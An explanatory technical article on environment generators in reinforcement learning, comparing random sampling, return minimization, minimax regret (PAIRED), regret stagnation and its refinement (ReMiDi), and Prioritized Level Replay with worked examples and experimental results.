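# What environment generators optimize: regret, learning progress, novelty and interestingness

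## Environment generators and what they can be said to optimize

An environment generator is a program that makes or selects the tasks on which another program, the learner, trains. Researchers use generators because learners often fail in settings only slightly different from the ones they trained in (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*), and writing a varied enough set of tasks by hand is slow and tends to miss cases. Early research used simulated mazes, race tracks and walking robots. More recently, researchers have also applied the approach to language models, with one model writing programming or mathematics problems and another trying to solve them.

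Generators differ in how they choose tasks, where a task is one training problem with its world and its reward. Some favor tasks on which the learner falls far short of the best possible result, and some favor tasks on which it is improving. Others favor tasks unlike earlier ones, or tasks that a large language model rates as interesting. Researchers also call a task a "level" or "environment", the generator a "teacher", "adversary" or "proposer", and the learner a "student", "protagonist" or "solver".

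### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step the learner receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over one attempt. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is typically a little below 1. With γ at 0.995, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.61 to the return.

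Most work on generators trains learners with policy gradient methods, which Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), describes in detail. The learner makes a batch of attempts, and the update then makes actions more likely if they led to a better return than expected and less likely if they led to a worse one. If every attempt at a task ends with the same return, and the learner's own estimate already matches it, no action did better or worse than expected and the task teaches almost nothing. This applies both to tasks the learner always solves and to tasks it always fails.

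A generator also needs something to vary. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used a maze with movable walls in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The grid is 15 by 15 tiles, including a border, which leaves 169 tiles inside. The generator places the learner, then the goal, then up to 50 walls. The learner sees only a five-by-five patch of the grid. It receives a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, depending on how quickly it gets there, and no reward if it runs out of time. The positions of all these objects are the task's free parameters, and each complete setting of them, written θ, is one task. The designer supplies the rules of the maze and leaves θ open. Dennis and colleagues called the problem of setting θ automatically "unsupervised environment design".

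### The loop, and two ways of supplying tasks

The learner starts with a random policy. The generator picks tasks, the learner trains on them, and the generator picks again based on the updated policy. This loop repeats until the policy settles or the computing budget runs out. Researchers then test the learner on tasks it did not see in training. Mathematically, a generator is a function from policies to probability distributions over θ.

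That definition doesn't require the function to use the policy. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent builds simulated scenes for a second agent, the learner, to act in. The coding agent can run "open-loop", with no information about how the learner is doing, or it can receive the learner's results between rounds. With that feedback, it raises the difficulty where success rates have leveled off and lowers it where the learner is stuck. This closed loop gave better results than training on fixed scenes.

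Some generators make tasks and others only select them. The maze generator of Dennis and colleagues is a neural network that places every wall and is trained by reinforcement learning to raise its own score. Prioritized Level Replay, or PLR, is a curator, a generator that only selects. It stores tasks produced by some other process, scores each one and returns the learner to those with high scores. Jiang and colleagues point out a trade-off between the two. A network that makes tasks could go on producing new ones indefinitely, but it adapts slowly because it changes by small updates. A curator can switch tasks at once, but only to tasks already in its store. Both rank tasks by a score, which is the important part for the question of what they optimize, though a curator is also limited by the best task it is given.

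### Four meanings of "objective"

Ask what such a system optimizes and there are four reasonable answers.

In one sense, a generator optimizes the score it uses to rank tasks. This score is nearly always a stand-in for what designers usually care about, which is how well the learner will do on some set of target tasks after a given amount of training. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2020) give this as the main objective of the whole field in *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*. It is hard to optimize directly, so generators use surrogates such as learning progress or diversity.

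The learner maximizes another quantity, the return, on whatever tasks it gets. This objective can directly conflict with the score. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies language models that train on problems they write for themselves. The reward for writing a problem grows with its difficulty for the current solver, while the solver is rewarded for correct answers.

A generator can also be described by the property that it and the learner would have at equilibrium. This description treats the two as players in a game, each with its own payoff. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Theorists can sometimes prove that a learner at equilibrium has a desirable property, such as a worst result at least as good as that of any other policy. Such a proof doesn't establish that training will reach the equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning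 with several agents may not converge.

Finally, a claim about what a generator optimizes can refer to the tasks and policy that a finite training run on real hardware produces. Jiang and colleagues ran the method of Dennis and colleagues, which does have an equilibrium guarantee, on a car-racing simulator. The method measures one learner against a second, and the generator often drifted to simple tracks that happened to suit the second. Even the score may not measure what its name suggests. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two widely used scores meant to estimate how far the learner falls short of the best possible result. In a robot-navigation simulator, the scores instead tracked how often the learner already succeeded.

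A statement about what a generator optimizes can therefore be true of its score but not of its results, or true at equilibrium but not in any run so far. The question needs an answer in each of the four senses.

### Six tasks

To see how generators differ, suppose there are six tasks to choose from. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so without discounting, the learner's average return on a task is its success rate.

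| Task | Success rate now | Success rate earlier | Best possible rate | Times practiced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 500 |
| Frontier | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Near-copy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Distant | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The frontier task is one the learner solves half the time and is getting better at. The near-copy task is an old task with one number changed, so the learner must gather seven pieces of wood instead of six. The coin-toss task rewards the learner for correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin, which no policy can do more than half the time on average. The distant task has a solution that the learner has never found. The impossible task has no solution, like a maze whose walls seal off the goal.

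Training records supply three of the four columns. The fourth, the best possible rate, depends on what an ideal policy would achieve, which is unknown in most settings.

### Drawing tasks at random

The simplest generator is domain randomization, which draws θ at random, often uniformly, without using any information about the learner. In the terms above, it gives every task the same score.

Random sampling can work very well. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it then located real objects to within 1.5 centimeters. They thought that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look like one more variation. Jiang's thesis calls random sampling an often strong baseline, and when Rutherford and colleagues tried the leading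 adaptive methods on a navigation problem with four robots, none beat random sampling.

Random generation may rarely produce tasks that are useful for training. There are more than 10⁴⁰ ways to place 50 walls in the maze used by Dennis and colleagues, and nearly all of them scatter the walls and leave no long corridors. Learners trained on such layouts solved 0% of trials in two hard human-designed mazes, called Labyrinth and Maze. Learners trained by the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed solved 40% and 18%, respectively.

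Random drawing also does not adapt. In the six-task example, each task always gets a sixth of the practice. The learner has no room to improve on Mastered, Coin toss or Impossible, and Distant gives no signal yet. Only a third of the practice is useful, and half of that is spent on a near-copy. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) compared uniform sampling of subtasks with a curator that favored the subtasks on which the learner was improving fastest. Learning was about ten times faster with the curator.

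Random drawing can also reward a policy that fails some tasks over one that never fails, because the learner maximizes its average return over the distribution. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five equally likely tasks, where a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on all five. Each of five other policies scores 100 on four tasks and 0 on the remaining one, which differs for each policy. These five policies average 80, so each beats the first on average return. Changing the odds does not help, since for any fixed distribution at least one of the five still averages 80 or more.

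### Minimizing the learner's return

If random tasks are too easy or too unstructured, a generator can look for hard ones instead. A return-minimizing generator, usually called a minimax adversary, picks the θ on which the current policy's average return is lowest. At equilibrium, the policy is maximin, meaning that its return on its worst task is as high as possible, which seems to make it robust.

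In the table, the generator's score depends only on the first column of numbers, where Distant and Impossible both have a value of 0. They therefore tie for the top place, although the learner could eventually solve Distant and would waste its time on Impossible.

The tie lasts only until the learner improves at Distant. Suppose the generator happens to pick Distant and the learner, after much practice, begins to solve it one time in ten. The learner's return is now 0.1 on Distant and still 0 on Impossible, so the generator switches to Impossible. It will stay there, because practice can't raise the return on a task without a solution. In the maze, the generator is even more likely to end up with an impossible task, since sealing off a goal takes at most four walls and building a long but passable route takes many walls in the right places.

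The equilibrium property doesn't solve the problem either. With Impossible in the set, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so every policy is maximin, including the random one the learner started with. The maximin rule can even be harmful when some failures score slightly lower than others. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 0 on two tasks, while a second scores 100 on the first task and −1 on the other, which no policy can solve. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst score is higher, even though it fails both tasks.

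The experimental results match the arithmetic. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot against an adversary that could push on its joints. They first capped the pushes at a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the cap to full strength over 300 rounds. At full strength, the adversary drove the robot's return to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. In the mazes, learners trained by a return-minimizing generator solved 10% of trials in Labyrinth and none in Maze, hardly better than learners trained on randomly drawn mazes.

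Return-minimizing generators are still in use. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) have a language model write several variants of the current task as Python code, and keep the variant on which the current mixture of policies does worst. For the maze tasks, they added handwritten checks that each maze has a solution. They suggest that future work could avoid unsolvable tasks by using regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the learner's own.

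Rutherford and colleagues scored navigation tasks by 1 minus the success rate, which is equivalent to the return-minimizing score when rewards are 1 and 0. The method matched the best one they tested when they sampled only solvable tasks, but it did poorly when they included unsolvable tasks, because those received the highest scores and were prioritized.

Language-model training commonly uses a cruder filter. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), a method for training one model to write problems for another, a common reward for the problem writer is 1 minus the solve rate, given only if the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. This excludes Impossible without anyone having to know the best possible solve rate, and it also excludes Distant. Of the three remaining tasks, Frontier and Coin toss share the highest score, 0.5, although the solver can still improve only on Frontier.

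## Minimax regret: the game in PAIRED

A learner can get a return of 0 either because it has yet to learn the task or because the task has no solution. Regret separates these cases by comparing the learner's return with the best return any policy could get on the same task.

### Regret and Savage's rule

Write U(π, θ) for the average return of policy π on task θ. Then

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

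Regret is zero wherever the learner already does as well as any policy could, whether it has mastered the task or the task has no solution. The benchmark is the best policy for that one task, even if the same policy would do badly on every other task. A minimax regret policy keeps its largest regret over all tasks as small as possible, so it achieves

min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ)

The minimax regret rule comes from statistics. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald described statistical decisions as a game against nature, in which a person chooses an act without knowing the state of the world or how probable each state is. Decision theorists call this a decision under ignorance. Wald's rule was to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. In 1951, Leonard Savage argued for measuring each outcome against the best that any act could have achieved in the same state. Savage thought that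 without this comparison, Wald's rule was too pessimistic, and that in some cases no amount of evidence would change the decision.

Suppose a person has no idea how likely rain is, must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and rates the four outcomes as follows.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 2 | 4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

Under Wald's rule the person carries the umbrella, because the worst outcome is 2 with it and 0 without it. Savage's rule uses regret, which is calculated by subtracting each number from the highest one in its column. Carrying the umbrella has a regret of 0 in rain and 6 in dry weather, while leaving it has a regret of 2 in rain and 0 in dry weather. Leaving it has the smaller maximum regret, so the person leaves it at home. Rain has little influence on this choice because a rainy day is poor with or without an umbrella.

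Because regret depends on the best available option, a new option can reverse the ranking of the old ones even if nobody chooses it. If the person could also drive, with a rating of 9 in rain and 2 in dry weather, the largest regrets would be 7 for carrying, 9 for leaving and 8 for driving, so carrying would now be the minimax regret choice. Economists call this menu dependence. In training, the minimax regret policy similarly depends on which policies count as possible. For example, a benchmark policy with a better memory could raise the regret on some tasks and so change which policy has the smallest maximum regret.

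Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studied rules for decisions under ignorance axiomatically, and Dennis and colleagues used its terms to classify generators. Drawing tasks uniformly at random corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats unknown possibilities as equally likely. A return-minimizing generator corresponds to Wald's rule and a regret-maximizing one to Savage's. Dennis and colleagues also proved that, for finite problems, nearly any reasonable rule for ranking policies is equivalent to ranking them by their average return on the tasks that some generator would pick for them. Choosing a generator therefore amounts to choosing a decision rule. The main condition for this result is that the rule must rank one policy above another if the first policy's worst result beats the second's best.

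### The six tasks scored by regret

For the six example tasks, regret is the best possible success rate minus the current one.

| Task | Success rate now | Best possible rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Frontier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Near-copy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distant | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Impossible no longer ties for the top place, and Coin toss drops to 0 although the learner fails it half the time. But Distant now scores highest, and the learner has never succeeded on it and so has no signal to learn from. Regret measures how much the learner could improve, even though it may have no way to start. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) also points out that tasks with high regret may not be conducive to learning at all. A generator that maximized true regret would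 keep returning the learner to Distant until the learner solved it by luck.

### How PAIRED works

The best possible return is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training another agent alongside the learner. Their method is called PAIRED, for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, and it has three neural networks. One is the generator. Another is the learner, which they call the protagonist. The last is the antagonist, which has the same design as the learner and practices on the same tasks. In the maze, one round of training goes like this:

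1. The generator builds a maze.
2. The learner and the antagonist each make several attempts at the finished maze, without observing each other.
3. The program subtracts the learner's average return from the antagonist's best return. The difference is the estimated regret.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, and the learner receives its negative. All three networks then update by reinforcement learning.

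The learner cannot affect the antagonist's return, so it can reduce the difference only by raising its own return. Dennis and colleagues also tried giving both agents the maze's ordinary reward while the generator still maximized regret. Learners trained that way solved longer mazes, perhaps because the estimated regret is noisy. But the agents tested on unfamiliar mazes were trained on regret.

If the generator seals off the goal, both agents fail, the difference between their returns is zero, and the generator gets no reward. It also gets no reward for a maze that both agents solve equally fast. It gets a reward only for mazes on which the antagonist does better than the learner.

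Among mazes that the antagonist solves and the learner fails, the generator gets the most reward from the easiest, provided that the agents' reward includes a bonus for speed. The reward for solving a maze is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). Suppose both agents have 250 steps, and the antagonist solves one maze in 25 steps and another in 75, while the learner fails both. The antagonist's return is 0.91 on the shorter maze and 0.73 on the longer one, and the learner's is 0 on both, so the generator gets more reward from the shorter maze. Without the speed bonus, it would get 1 from either maze and have no incentive to choose the easier one. Once the learner can solve the shorter maze, the difference between the agents' returns shrinks, and the generator has to look for something harder. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational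 psychology for tasks just beyond what a pupil can do alone.

This score differs from true regret on some of the six tasks. If the antagonist is about as capable as the learner, it fails Distant too, so Distant scores 0 instead of 1. This helps, because practice on Distant would teach the learner nothing yet. The score overestimates regret on Coin toss. With four attempts, the antagonist guesses correctly at least once about 94% of the time, so its best return averages 0.94. The learner averages 0.5, so the estimated regret is about 0.44, even though nobody can improve at the task.

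The design also has a conflict of interest, because the antagonist both sets the standard and shares the generator's reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leads the generator to favor the antagonist, as happened on the car-racing tracks.

### Success wherever success is possible

Dennis and colleagues proved two main results about minimax regret. One concerns the rule itself and holds however the policy comes about. It applies to problems in which every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, under these conditions:

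- Every success earns more than every failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns among successes, and also larger than the spread among failures.
- Some single policy succeeds on every task on which success is possible.

A minimax regret policy then also succeeds on every task on which success is possible.

To prove this, let C be the gap. The policy that succeeds on every solvable task has a regret below C on all tasks, because it and the best policy either both succeed or both fail, and two successes or two failures differ in return by less than C. A policy that fails a solvable task has a regret of at least C there, because a successful return was available. Its largest regret is therefore higher, so it cannot be a minimax regret policy.

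The result covers the two earlier examples in which the other rules chose badly. In one, maximin selected a policy that fails both tasks. That policy has a largest regret of 100, compared with 1 for the other policy, so minimax regret selects the other policy. In the other example, the policy that scores 75 on all five tasks has a largest regret of 25, compared with 100 for each policy with a higher average.

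PAIRED's own maze environment does not meet the theorem's conditions. Because of the speed bonus, scores for success vary by up to 0.9, while the worst success scores only 0.1 more than a failure. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a minimax regret policy that fails some long mazes in order to be quicker in short ones. The speed bonus is also what rewards the generator for starting with easy tasks.

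### The policy at equilibrium

The other main result is that the learner has a minimax regret policy if the three networks are at a Nash equilibrium and the generator and the antagonist also could not do better by changing their strategies together.

To see why, treat the generator and the antagonist as one player that chooses both a task and a rival policy. Whatever this player gains, the learner loses, so the game is zero-sum. Let v be the learner's average regret at equilibrium. The combined player can't raise regret above v with any task or rival, so v is the worst-case regret of the learner's policy. If the combined player keeps its strategy, the learner can't get below v by switching policies. Every other policy therefore has a regret of at least v on some task, so none has a better worst case. The rival that outperforms the learner by the most on a given task is the best policy for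 that task, so the regret in this argument is true regret.

Requiring the generator and antagonist to coordinate is a strong condition. Suppose the generator always seals off the goal, and the learner and antagonist both stand still in every maze. No network can gain by changing alone. If the learner or the antagonist starts to move, it still can't reach the goal. If the generator opens the maze, neither agent moves, so the difference stays at zero. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the learner solves nothing. The theorem's extra condition excludes it because the generator and antagonist could gain by changing together, with the generator opening the maze and the antagonist walking to the goal.

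Without coordination between the antagonist and the generator, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that, at equilibrium, the learner does at least as well as the antagonist on every task. The learner can always match the antagonist's score by copying it, so the antagonist can't score higher on the tasks the generator proposes. If the antagonist scored higher on some other task, the generator would switch to that task. The strength of this guarantee depends on how good the antagonist is.

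The PAIRED paper also tested two versions in which no agent is permanently the antagonist. In one, whichever of two agents did better on a maze set the standard for that maze. In the other, the best agent in a larger population set it. Both versions did worse than PAIRED but better than random sampling and return minimization on unfamiliar mazes. The paper suggests that the loss of coordination caused the weaker results.

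### The maze experiments

In the main experiments, Dennis and colleagues trained learners with the same network design using PAIRED, a return-minimizing generator, or random mazes. They ran each method five times from different random starts. They tested every learner ten times in each of several mazes it had not seen in training, so each percentage below comes from 50 trials.

All the methods did well in an empty grid and reasonably well in one with 50 scattered walls, where the return-minimizing generator's learners did worst. The differences grew with the length of the route. Only PAIRED's learners had success rates above 10% in Labyrinth and Maze, reaching 40% in Labyrinth and 18% in Maze.

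A possible reason is that PAIRED's generator began with training mazes that had few walls and short routes, then added walls and lengthened the routes as both agents improved. In the hopping-robot experiment, PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible even after the researchers lifted the limit on its pushes against the robot, and the robot trained this way coped better with changes in mass and friction.

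PAIRED also depended on how the generator built its mazes. In an alternative design, the generator moved across the grid tile by tile and chose what to put on each one. Learners trained this way solved mazes with routes averaging only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the usual design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained generator produced mostly impossible mazes. If both agents fail every maze, the generator's reward is always zero, so it has nothing to learn from.

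These results are now mainly of historical interest. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that PAIRED did about as well as random sampling in standard mazes, and they note that curators generally outperform generators that learn to build tasks. One problem is that a weak antagonist's return understates the best possible return. Another is that the generator places dozens of objects before it gets a single score, which makes it hard to tell which placements mattered. Mead and colleagues had their generator build each part of the maze only as the learner came within sight of it, so that each part could be rewarded separately. Combined with a new estimate of regret, this method matched or beat curators in small mazes and did substantially better in larger ones.

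### Regret stagnation

A better estimate of regret would not remove every problem, because there is some regret that training cannot reduce. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, explain this with two T-shaped mazes. The learner walks to a junction and turns left or right. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and the learner can't see which maze it is in. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn −1.

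Suppose the learner turns left with probability q. Its average return in the left-hand maze is 2q − 1. The best possible return there is 1, from a policy that always turns left, so the learner's regret is 2 − 2q. In the right-hand maze its regret is 2q. If q is one half, both regrets equal 1, and any other value of q raises one of them above 1. Training therefore cannot reduce the worst-case regret below 1.

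If the generator can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, regret in those mazes is at most 0.9, even for a learner that fails all of them. Once the learner turns at random in the T-mazes, a generator that maximizes regret will choose each of the two T-mazes half the time and never choose an ordinary one. The learner could still learn to solve the ordinary mazes without doing worse in the T-mazes, because it can tell the two kinds apart, but it never gets to practice them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

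The same problem arises in the six-task example if the generator sets the coin as part of θ. Coin toss had a regret of 0 because the toss happened at random inside the task. With the coin in θ, there are two tasks, Heads and Tails, which look identical to the learner. Always guessing heads succeeds every time on Heads, and always guessing tails does the same on Tails, so the best possible success rate on each is 1. A learner that guesses at random has a regret of 0.5 on both. The minimax regret bound is now at least 0.5. If the learner mastered Distant, it would already meet that bound on every task, although it would still fail Frontier half the time.

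Stagnation therefore depends on the sizes of the rewards. The generator proposes ordinary tasks until their regret falls to the level of the regret that can't be removed, then stops proposing them. In the T-maze example, ordinary mazes start below that level, so the learner may never practice them.

### Refining the rule

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. Training begins with the ordinary game. Once that game reaches equilibrium, the learner's behavior is fixed in every situation that can arise on the tasks the generator has been choosing. A new game then starts on the remaining tasks, and the learner may change its behavior only in situations where it is not yet fixed. The process repeats until no tasks remain. In the example, the first game fixes what the learner does at the T-junction, and a later one trains it on ordinary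 mazes.

They proved that after each new game, the policy is still a minimax regret policy, its regret on the earlier tasks is unchanged, and its largest regret on the remaining tasks does not rise. The final policy also acts consistently with Bayesian reasoning in any situation it can reach, which means it acts as though it had started with probabilities for the different tasks, updated them on what it observed and chosen the best action.

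The restriction to new situations matters because applying the minimax regret rule afresh at every point in a task can undo the original guarantee, as Beukman and colleagues show. Their example has two tasks, A and B. The learner sees a signal that matches the task 99% of the time, then bets $100 on which task it is in. If it always bets with the signal, it wins $98 on average in either task, $2 short of the best possible result. If it instead reapplies the rule after seeing the signal, it hedges by betting at random, because both tasks are still possible and the rule does not use their probabilities. Its regret over the whole task then rises from $2 to $100.

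Refinement also has a drawback, because behavior fixed in an early game can limit what the learner achieves later. The final policy has the lowest worst-case regret on the remaining tasks among policies that keep the earlier behavior, but a policy free to change that behavior might achieve lower worst-case regret on those tasks.

### Testing the refinement

To test the idea, Beukman and colleagues built an algorithm called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) on top of a version of the curator PLR. ReMiDi fills one store with high-regret tasks and trains on it for a fixed number of rounds, then starts another. It keeps a task out of the new store if the whole attempt looks the same to the learner as one from an earlier store. It also updates the policy only on the parts of an attempt that look new. For comparison, they ran PLR with the same scores and a version that minimized return.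 In the mazes, they could calculate regret exactly from the shortest route, so errors in estimating regret can't explain those results.

Given a mix of T-mazes and ordinary mazes, PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its learners did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi sampled T-mazes at first, then ordinary mazes, and its learners solved more of the test mazes. In another experiment, half of the randomly generated mazes had a "blindfold" that blanked out everything the learner could see. PLR trained mostly on the blindfolded mazes. Its learners still solved many of the test mazes, which had no blindfold, but fewer than ReMiDi's did.

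The clearest result came from a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The learner sometimes sees which one. When the answer is visible, the correct lever earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. When it is hidden, they earn 10 and −10. Guessing when the answer is hidden leaves a regret of about 19.7 that can't be reduced, while regret when it is visible is never more than 2. PLR and ReMiDi did equally well with hidden answers, succeeding about once in 64 tries, the best possible rate. With visible answers, ReMiDi's learner was always right, while PLR's had hardly ever trained on such cases and failed.

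The last experiment used simulated robots. Some tasks required walking forward despite disturbances to the robot's movements, and others rewarded or punished an arbitrary action that the robot could not work out, with 10,000 points at stake. The table gives returns for walking without disturbances, averaged over ten runs.

| Robot | PLR with regret | Return minimization | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
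| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed all these problems to contain a lot of regret that training can't remove, so the results show that the failure can happen but not how common it is. They say it has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every task. The imprecise scores that generators use in practice also reduce its effect. PAIRED's antagonist, for instance, sees no more of a T-maze than the learner does, so it gains an advantage there only if it and the generator settle on the same side. The researchers expect stagnation to matter more as regret estimates improve and tasks become more complex.

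ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier task. This was easy in these simulators but may be impractical elsewhere.

### What the pair optimizes at equilibrium

If the game reaches equilibrium, which training does not guarantee, the learner's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret, W. On every task that θ can describe, the learner falls at most W short of the best possible return. The generator chooses only tasks on which the shortfall is exactly W. It no longer supplies new challenges, because its choices only keep the learner from lowering its worst-case regret.

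A limit on regret that holds for each task also holds for any mixture of them, so users don't need to know in advance how often each task will come up. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) applied this to the case where the learner can see which task it is in. One policy can then be optimal everywhere, so W is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum gets within ε of the best average return on any mixture of the tasks. If the generator only comes close to finding the worst tasks, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far it falls short. If the learner can't always see which task it is in, the limit must also include the regret that no single policy can avoid. Training on random tasks gives no comparable guarantee.

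The equilibrium condition requires only that a policy's regret be at most W on every task. If W is 0, every policy that qualifies is optimal on every task. If W is large, the qualifying policies can differ enormously on the tasks that the generator has stopped choosing, yet they are all equally good by the minimax regret criterion. Beukman and colleagues note that which of them a training run reaches typically depends on chance and on how the network was initialized.

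## Estimated regret and intermediate difficulty

PAIRED estimates the best possible return by training a second agent. Most later methods train no second agent and instead estimate regret from the learner's predicted return, actual return, and best return so far on a task. These estimates take little compute, but the generator then optimizes them instead of true regret, and the two can rank tasks very differently.

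### Prioritized level replay

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) introduced PLR, a curator for simulators in which a numeric seed determines each task, so reusing a seed recreates its task. For each task the learner has seen, PLR stores the seed, a score, and the time of the last attempt. Before every attempt, it chooses at random whether to replay a stored task or draw a new one. In the original experiments, the learner had a fixed set of training tasks, and the probability of a replay was the fraction of them it had already seen. Later versions often use a fixed probability, such as one half.

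The score relies on the learner's value estimate, V(o), which is a prediction of the return still to come after observation o. Policy gradient methods usually train this prediction alongside the policy. At each time step t, the prediction error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

The error is positive if the step went better than predicted. Adding the errors from later steps, with less weight the later they come, gives the advantage estimate:

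Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here λ is between 0 and 1 and controls how much later errors count. The original PLR score is the average absolute value of Aₜ over the latest attempt.

A learner's prediction error is small on tasks it has mastered and on tasks it always fails, because it learns to predict failure on the latter. The error stays large on tasks at the edge of its ability, where results vary. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel therefore expected that replaying tasks with large errors would lead the learner from easy tasks to harder ones without anyone labeling their difficulty.

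PLR turns scores into probabilities by rank. It gives the highest-scoring task a weight of 1, the next ½, the next ⅓ and so on, then raises each weight to the power 1/β. With three stored tasks and β at 1, the replay probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%. With β at 0.3, they are 89%, 9% and 2%. Ranking worked better than using the scores directly or always choosing the top task.

A stored score describes the learner as it was at its last attempt, which may be long ago. PLR therefore mixes in a second distribution:

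P(replay) = (1 − ρ) × P(score) + ρ × P(staleness)

A task's staleness probability is proportional to the number of attempts on all tasks since the learner last played it. This term gives the learner some practice on tasks with low scores, and it may be the main source of practice on a task like Distant, which the learner has never solved.

The original paper tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. In 10 of the games, agents trained with PLR played unfamiliar levels significantly better than agents trained with uniform sampling. Combined with the previous leading method, PLR raised returns on unfamiliar levels by more than 76% over standard training.

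### Two estimates of regret

Prediction error is not regret, because an attempt that goes worse than predicted raises the score as much as one that goes better. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that are closer to regret. Positive value loss, or PVL, counts only the steps at which the advantage is positive:

PVL = (1/T) × Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0)

where T is the number of steps in the attempt. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, uses R_max, the highest return the learner has ever had on the task:

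MaxMC = (1/T) × Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

PVL and MaxMC both compare the learner's prediction with its own results: PVL uses the latest attempt, and MaxMC uses the best attempt so far.

If the value estimate equals the success rate p throughout an attempt, and γ and λ are 1, the advantage in each of the six example tasks is the result (1 or 0) minus p. The result exceeds the value estimate by 1 − p with probability p, so PVL averages p(1 − p). MaxMC is 1 − p if the learner has ever succeeded and 0 otherwise.

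| Task | Success rate now | True regret | MaxMC | Average PVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Near-copy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Distant | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both estimates are wrong on the same two tasks. Coin toss rises to tie for first place because MaxMC treats one lucky guess as a result the learner could get every time. It will stay there, since practice can't raise the success rate. Distant has the highest true regret, but its estimate drops to 0 because the learner has no past success to compare its results with.

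If the learner solved Distant once by luck, Distant's MaxMC score would jump to nearly 1 and it would rank first on that measure, while its average PVL would hardly change.

### Training only on replayed tasks

PLR began as a heuristic with no guarantee about the resulting policy. Jiang and colleagues supplied one by describing it as a game with two teachers. A curator that maximizes regret supplies a share s of the learner's practice, and a random generator supplies the rest. They proved that at equilibrium the learner's worst-case regret is within

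2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − s)

of the smallest possible value, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. The gap exists because the learner also gains from doing well on random tasks, and may give up some robustness for it. If returns range from 0 to 1 and half the practice comes from the curator, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. At a 90% share the bound is 0.2, and at 100% it is 0.

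The result suggests updating the policy only on replayed tasks. The learner still attempts new random tasks, but only so that the curator can score them. With this change, known as robust PLR, the learner has a minimax regret policy at equilibrium even though it trains on less data.

The proof assumes a curator that maximizes true regret over every possible task. In practice, the curator ranks tasks by PVL or MaxMC and can choose only from those the random generator has produced. So the guarantee applies only to an idealized version of the method and, as with PAIRED, only at equilibrium.

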